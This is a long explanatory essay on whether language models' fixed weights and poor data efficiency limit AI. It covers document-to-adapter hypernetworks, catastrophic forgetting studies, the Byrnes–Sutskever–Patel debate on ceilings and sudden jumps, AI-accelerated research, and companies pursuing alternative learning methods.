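The simplest way to put new information into a model's weights is to train on it, but this is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less than a second.

Their method produces a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapted layer uses W + αBA in place of its weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning B has eight columns and A has eight rows, needs only 64,000.

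Developers normally find A and B by context distillation. They have the model answer questions with a document in its prompt, then train the adapter until the model gives the same answers without the document. Charakorn's team instead trained a second network, a hypernetwork, on a very large number of documents to predict the adapter this process should produce. A new document then needs only one pass through the hypernetwork. For long documents, the hypernetwork makes an adapter for each section and joins the adapters.

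On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, a 2-billion-parameter model with these adapters scored 82.5% as high as the same model with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds per passage and scored lower. A version of the hypernetwork trained on texts of up to 256 tokens could still store a number hidden in about 40,000 tokens of filler, five times as much text as the model itself could process at once.

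However, distillation teaches the model to behave as if the document were in its prompt. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its prompt, its own answers are poor training targets for the adapter. Doc-to-LoRA is useful for remembering documents, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, and he doesn't count it as real continual learning.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by training the hypernetwork on correct text instead of the model's own answers. The method also works on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, whereas earlier systems had stopped at 14 billion. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4% without one. That is good evidence of recall, but a model can predict the right token without reasoning with what it has stored.

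Adapters also accumulate when a model stores one for every document. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that the model must then either choose between them, which fails when a question involves several documents, or combine them all and keep growing. They instead merge the hypernetwork's internal descriptions of the documents and turn the result into a single adapter of fixed size. This worked better than merging finished adapters, but they tested it on at most ten passages at a time.

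Patel wanted a model that improves when someone corrects it, and learning from documents doesn't quite achieve that. *vSFT* (2026) comes closer by using a hypernetwork to turn a supervisor's conversational feedback into changes to an agent's weights while the agent works.

### Forgetting

Changing the weights repeatedly can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves the answer to a new question can worsen the answers to old ones, and the new data contains nothing that would reveal the damage.

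*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measured this by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions tested whether the model could use the fact as well as repeat it, for instance by asking whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

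When the team taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts at the end. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it could answer 46%. What mattered was how they taught the *later* facts:

| How the team taught the first fact | Still correct after ten facts taught by repetition | Still correct after ten facts taught by varied examples |
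|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| By varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So narrow training on new facts caused the damage, and learning the old fact more thoroughly did not protect it. The old facts had not vanished completely. When the model could no longer answer any questions about a fact taught by repetition, it still typically kept 69% of the original increase in the log-probability it gave to the statement itself.

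Twenty facts is very little to learn, and a model that loses more than half of its ability to use them is very far from a person after a year in a new job. But this was a small model, and the team did not use replay, which mixes old material into the new training and is among the most effective remedies. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting an open model called Nemotron 3 Super while also training it on data from its original training and on answers that the unmodified model had written. Fallah's team also found replay critical for learning efficiently from each experience. The brain may do something similar when the hippocampus replays old routes, but a developer has to store or recreate the old data and pay to train on it again.

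Reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than training on examples written by someone else. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model forgets more as its output probabilities move further from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning can teach a new task with a much smaller shift. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models and attributed it to the model training on its own answers.

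This protection can have drawbacks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that when a 3-billion-parameter model was learning to answer science questions, reinforcement learning preserved more of its existing circuits but taught it the new task more slowly. Reinforcement learning also can't help a model that never produces a good answer to learn from. In O'Neill's experiment, training on the model's own answers preserved 27% to 31% of earlier knowledge, compared with 13% when a teacher wrote the answers in advance, but ordinary training on varied examples did best.

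Developers can therefore reduce forgetting, often by a lot, when they add one large batch of new skills and can check the results. They have much less evidence that a model can safely learn from thousands of small lessons in a row, as a brain does.

### Minutes, months and decades

Fixed weights don't limit a model much over minutes or hours. It can read the instructions, try things and take notes, and it may need less experience than a person. Byrnes himself says that future language models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute, because people can't build many new concepts in that time either.

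Over months, the size of the prompt starts to matter. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 40,000 tokens, so a prompt of a million tokens would hold 25 days of conversation. Ten years would need about 146 million tokens. A model can condense its notes or search them, but it has to recognize what will be important later, and it can't make a skill automatic through practice. Adapters could help with both problems. But Lambert may be right that good records are enough for a job that mainly involves new facts about familiar kinds of things.

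Byrnes's argument is strongest for learning that takes decades, as when people develop new fields and learn to think in their terms. No experiment has shown a model with fixed weights doing anything like this, and the evidence from algorithm distillation falls far short of it. But developers choose to keep the weights fixed. If people or models write down a new science, developers can train the next model on it, and that model will then have the ideas in its weights. Byrnes also claims that language models couldn't do this by themselves, with nobody outside to choose the data or correct their mistakes. That is a separate prediction about training methods, which are still changing quickly.

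## What does the gap imply for what AI can do?

People draw at least four conclusions from the gap between brains and language models. There may be a limit to what the models can ever do. They may be able to match people, but only by using more resources. They may fail unpredictably at things that people find easy. AI may improve suddenly once somebody adds the missing parts. Someone can believe any one of these without the others, and the results from 2026 are much stronger evidence against some than against others.

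### A ceiling on ability

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected the models to keep improving and to earn their makers enormous revenue, but not to learn as well as a person does. He thought a system that could do that was 5 to 20 years away.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) made the more absolute claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add to them. For example, he expects that they will never write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He pointed out that people manage this without a non-human helper assigning them tasks and keeping the project on track.

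Since then, systems built on language models have solved problems that many people would have put well above any such ceiling. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A month earlier, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* described a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's AI. That result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which nearly all computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

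Byrnes had already softened his wording by then. In early 2026 he told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he should never have said language models would "plateau", since even chess engines keep getting better at chess. He admitted that the models were more powerful than he would have guessed in advance if pressed. But he still thought they would never equal a brain in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything in books, on the internet or in data that companies have commissioned.

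The Unique Games proof is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Byrnes could answer that the construction is made from mathematics the model had already encountered, whereas his argument about continual learning concerns whole subjects in which every concept is new. That answer would save the prediction but narrow it a great deal, because it had seemed to cover unsolved problems in general.

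In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So the proof doesn't show that a model could have chosen the problem and finished the project alone, which Byrnes's business example requires.

Mathematics also suits language models unusually well because a computer can check every step. The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read. The best evidence about work without automatic checking comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and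 Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This score rose about sixteenfold in a year, though the best model still fails on nearly three projects in five. If automatic checking fully explained the models' success, the score should have stayed very low while performance in mathematics rose. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with something to hand over, and the freelancer rarely needs to have spent months learning how the client's business works. The index is therefore weak evidence of how models would do in jobs where people decide for themselves what needs doing, or get better at the work over several years.

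In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), Patel defended moving the goalposts. He wrote that if he had been shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that there was more to intelligence than he had realized. He expected to conclude the same by 2030, when models would have made real progress on continual learning and earned hundreds of billions of dollars but would still lack something. Revising his view after a surprise is reasonable, but a supposed limit on AI that is raised after each result doesn't predict much.

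Other critics have not changed their minds much. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still considered language models a dead end in July 2026. Sutton now says that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital, but nobody can test this estimate without a way to measure the other three quarters.

### A higher cost for the same ability

A learner that needs too much data may still get there if somebody pays for the data. The LessWrong essay on data efficiency argues that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could still replace a great many workers. The developer pays for training once, and after that each extra copy costs only the computing power to run it. In symbols, automating a job pays off when

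N(w − c) > F

Here N is the number of years of human work that the trained model will replace, w is a worker's annual wage, c is the annual cost of running the model in the worker's place, and F is the cost of collecting the data and training on it. Suppose w is $60,000, c is $10,000, and F is $10 million. The developer then breaks even after replacing 200 years of work, which takes less than two hours in an occupation with a million workers but 40 years for a task done by only five people.

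Patel thinks that most work is more like the second case. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her job involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that it would not be worth the trouble, because her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and she has a hundred other small tasks that need judgment. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each part of their job.

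Patel sees the same problem in AI companies' spending. They pay an industry to build practice environments where models learn to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. If the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon, most of this would be pointless. He grants that it makes sense to teach a common tool once instead of separately for every customer, so the spending isn't proof of what the companies believe. His argument also depends on how much a model can learn from its prompt. If a model could learn to recognize macrophages from the laboratory's notes and twenty labelled slides, F would be close to zero.

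Having many copies can also make up for poor data efficiency. One reader of Patel's essay imagined a large group of agents that notices its own weaknesses, builds practice environments and retrains itself. Suppose such a group needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to master a job that takes a person a year. With 10,000 copies gathering experience at once, it would master the job in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

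This works only if the copies can do the job many times in parallel and have different experiences. The reader conceded that it wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. Patel adds that the millionth AI consultant will probably see little that the others haven't. Poor data efficiency should therefore matter most for tasks that come up rarely, take years or differ every time. Founding a company meets all three conditions, so Byrnes's example may be a good test of data efficiency even if it isn't a permanent limit on AI.

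### Uneven reliability

Sutskever told Patel that he found it hard to understand how models could do so well on difficult tests and still make such strange mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first bug.

Sutskever explained this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every standard technique. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate variations. He also suspects that developers design their training with the benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores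 more than ability.

Kelly and colleagues measured this unevenness in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, building on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

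The size of this drop shows that at least some of the failures come and go. If a model got 3% of the questions wrong because it could not do them, it would fail the same ones each time, and its consistency score would stay near 97%. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of failing each attempt, it would get all five attempts right on about 86% of questions, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. Intermittent failures fit Sutskever's description of the bugs better than a fixed list of missing skills does.

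Whether a failure that comes and goes matters depends on what the model is for:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 500 attempts | Twenty successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | Almost never |
| 50% | Almost certain | About one in a million |
| 97% | Almost certain | 54% |
| 99.9% | Almost certain | 98% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A model searching for a proof needs to succeed only once, because Lean will reject the failed attempts. When an agent handles a customer's insurance claim in twenty steps, every step has to be right, or there has to be a way to notice which one was wrong. A model can therefore contribute to a famous mathematical proof and still be a poor choice for unsupervised office work.

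A good value function should help here, because an agent that detects that things are going badly can stop and go back. But in Kelly's results, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text questions. A model that misreads a picture will reason from the wrong facts, and it may misjudge its progress for the same reason. The experiments with critics described earlier measured average accuracy, so they can't show whether a critic makes a model more consistent.

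The 14% failure rate shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use, because the researchers built the questions from known failures. Tests can also understate a model's weaknesses. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola argued in March 2026 that AI tests don't measure some abilities, and a model's weakness in those abilities won't lower its average score.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models abruptly. His argument goes roughly like this:

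1. The human cortex is much the same all over. It has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns what it knows.
2. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
3. This one design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.
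4. A fairly simple learning algorithm that can do all this must therefore exist, and nobody has found it. Language models don't have it, and their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.
5. Once somebody finds it, it will need very little of either.

He guesses that such an AI could train on one gaming graphics processor (GPU), and that it would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years. He thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away, "but who knows really".

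The guess about computing power would mean training with about a thousandth of the computation developers used for a language model in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. A good gaming GPU performs roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take about 290 days at full speed to do that many.

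If Byrnes is right, the new AI wouldn't need anyone to adapt it to each industry. When a person wants to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control, nobody starts a research project to redesign the human brain. The person practises for a few hours and gets better. Byrnes expects the same of a single AI design, and so he thinks that both economists and most AI researchers imagine far too much work between inventing such a system and seeing it everywhere. (He dreads this outcome and hopes that the people looking for the algorithm keep failing.)

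The first four steps make a decent case that better learning algorithms exist. Sutskever similarly told Patel that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or coding, so if people learn those well, they may "just have better machine learning, period".

Most of the forecast, though, depends on the fifth step. A short recipe can still take a lot of computing power or time to follow. A few hundred lines of code can describe a training run that fills a data centre, and the genome's recipe for a brain takes about 20 years to produce an adult. The history of AI is also inconclusive. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, needed only two GPUs in 2012, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. So a small group can find an important idea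 with little hardware. But as Patel replied, the transformer didn't become famous at once. Its importance became clear as people tested it with more computing power, and a delay like that gives other groups time to notice the idea.

### More computing power or less?

The LessWrong essay says that language models do lack some useful parts, including a world model for training and planning, but that adding them will probably require more computing power. Most known ways of learning more from each experience involve extra computation, such as replaying the experience, imagining alternatives or training a larger network. The essay predicts that training a human-level AI will take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer GPU can provide.

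Most of the experiments covered earlier saved data by using more computing power. Kim's team cut the data needed about fivefold, but assumed unlimited computing power, and the critics that reason in writing used about 4.5 times as much computing power as GRPO. The exceptions are Canon layers, which reduce the text needed with almost no extra computing, and training first on grid patterns, which makes later learning faster. But these savings are well under a factor of two, far short of the factor of a thousand that Byrnes needs.

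Byrnes replied that he expects cheap AI mainly because of his estimate of how much computing the brain does, not because of data efficiency. He bases that estimate on his views about what the brain's circuits are for. The essay therefore removes one possible argument for his forecast but doesn't affect his main one. Sutskever raised a more direct problem when he told Patel that neurons may do more computing than people think. If they do, an artificial brain would be expensive to run even with the right algorithm.

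A small experiment offers Byrnes some encouragement. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain each puzzle, and it scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. They put this on a par with the top three contest scores of 2025, at less than one five-thousandth of the price. When they combined the program with the previous year's winning neural network, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. So a different method can be thousands of times cheaper on some problems. However, Case and Danger gave their program built-in pattern-matchers for such puzzles, whereas Byrnes has in mind a system that learns everything for itself.

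The disagreement matters for regulation. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method is known, and governments would gain little by tracking every large data centre. If the essay is right, controlling access to large amounts of computing power will remain useful. Its author is less sure that such controls would work on a trained model, because it can be much smaller than whatever produced it and might run on a consumer GPU.

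Patel expects more gradual progress than Byrnes does. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers were still improving five years later. He thinks one company will make a partial breakthrough, its rivals will work out how from the product, and human-level continual learning will take another 5 to 10 years. He notes that earlier advantages, such as having more users or more synthetic data, have not put any company far ahead of the others. Even so, within a decade or two he expects billions of human-like minds that can copy themselves and pool what they learn.

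The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the need for a new method shouldn't reassure anyone. Companies put most of their effort into scaling up current methods because this still works. If it stopped working, they could all turn their researchers and computers to looking for something new at once. This is a good reply to people who think that needing a new method guarantees decades of delay. Byrnes never claimed that, so the argument doesn't conflict with his, and we can't tell from it how long the search would take.

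### Could language models find the missing methods?

If language models can do AI research, they may find a way to close the gap even if scaling them can't. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible". He wrote that people have been trying to find the algorithm for human-like learning for most of a century, and now a system without a child's ability to learn is supposed to discover it. He compared this to a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He also noted that a company expecting to automate its own researchers soon wouldn't need to teach its models to make consultants' slides.

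A reader replied that the models don't need to be brilliant if they can speed up ordinary research by writing all the code, analysing results and suggesting the next experiment. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the usual pace, a fivefold speed-up might cut that to between one and three.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has since provided some evidence about the actual speed-up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the difference probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

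A doubled pace would turn ten years of work into five, which is well short of the reader's figure but still substantial. It may not apply to this problem, though, because METR's estimate concerns how quickly models improve at tasks with clear goals. Researchers can achieve that improvement by refining existing methods, whereas Byrnes is talking about a method nobody has thought of. He expects language models to help with that search in the way Google and programming libraries do. He also says he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery, because he is worried about what comes afterwards.

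In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who say that a simple, powerful learning algorithm would have been found already. He wrote that nobody had proved the hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, yet the proof might look elegant in hindsight. A proof has since been found, after 167 years, which supports his point that important discoveries can take a long time. But a mathematician found it with a language model, Claude, which makes it harder to class language models with search engines. It also weakens Patel's objection, because Claude doesn't have a child's ability to learn either.

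A new learning algorithm may be harder to find than a proof because it is harder to check. Lean, a proof checker, can verify a step in a model's proof within seconds. To judge a learning algorithm, researchers have to train something with it, and a correct idea may look worthless until they get several other things right. Byrnes notes that there are already dozens of theories of how the cortex works, some with simulations, and that the simulations do nothing impressive. Even if one of these theories were nearly right, researchers might not be able to tell which.

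Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, fairly illustrates how uncertain informed people were by late November. He wrote that if trends continue, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

### What the rival companies have shown

Several of the critics have founded companies to build what they think is missing. By late 2026 these companies had raised billions of dollars and published little that would settle the argument.

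Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is the most secretive. He told Patel that it was investigating some ideas about generalization, which he wouldn't describe, to see whether they were right. His goal is a system like a very bright 15-year-old, who doesn't know much but can go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company has raised $7 billion. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that SSI published no research in its first two years and repeats rumours from August that a first model was about to appear. Early that month the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release it in August. A few weeks later Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's investors, said he had just been given access to a model that would be the year's most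 important release, but he didn't name it. SSI had apparently released nothing by early December.

The general approach of LeCun's AMI Labs, at least, is public, because he has published and lectured on JEPA for years. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in late May support the theory behind JEPA but show that current models "stay brittle". In September, one of AMI's vice-presidents said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

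David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $5 billion and that it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Those programs are good evidence that value functions and planning can produce superhuman skill in games. The company still has to show that they can produce such skill in a world without fixed rules or a score, and its public record so far is mainly hiring and funding.

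Sutton, of Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units in a network. His group published the algorithm in 2024 mainly to solve a related problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Showing that the same ideas stop a large model from forgetting would be a much bigger result.

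None of this is strong evidence against the companies' ideas. The companies are young, and one with a valuable method has good reasons to hide it. But their purchases suggest they don't expect a gaming GPU to be enough. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls Silver's company "anti-LLM" and reports that it will use Nvidia's latest data-centre hardware. SSI has access to the same hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever had told Patel that SSI needed less computing power than its rivals to prove its ideas, partly because they use so much of theirs to serve customers. He also said that having more would help anyone who wanted to build the best possible system.

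World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents the clearest product from a world-model company, a model that takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates views of places only partly shown in its input. The company says that Atlas beats specialized systems at reconstructing real scenes in three dimensions. World Labs seems comfortable with the mainstream approach. Atlas is a transformer, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute and expects this to continue.
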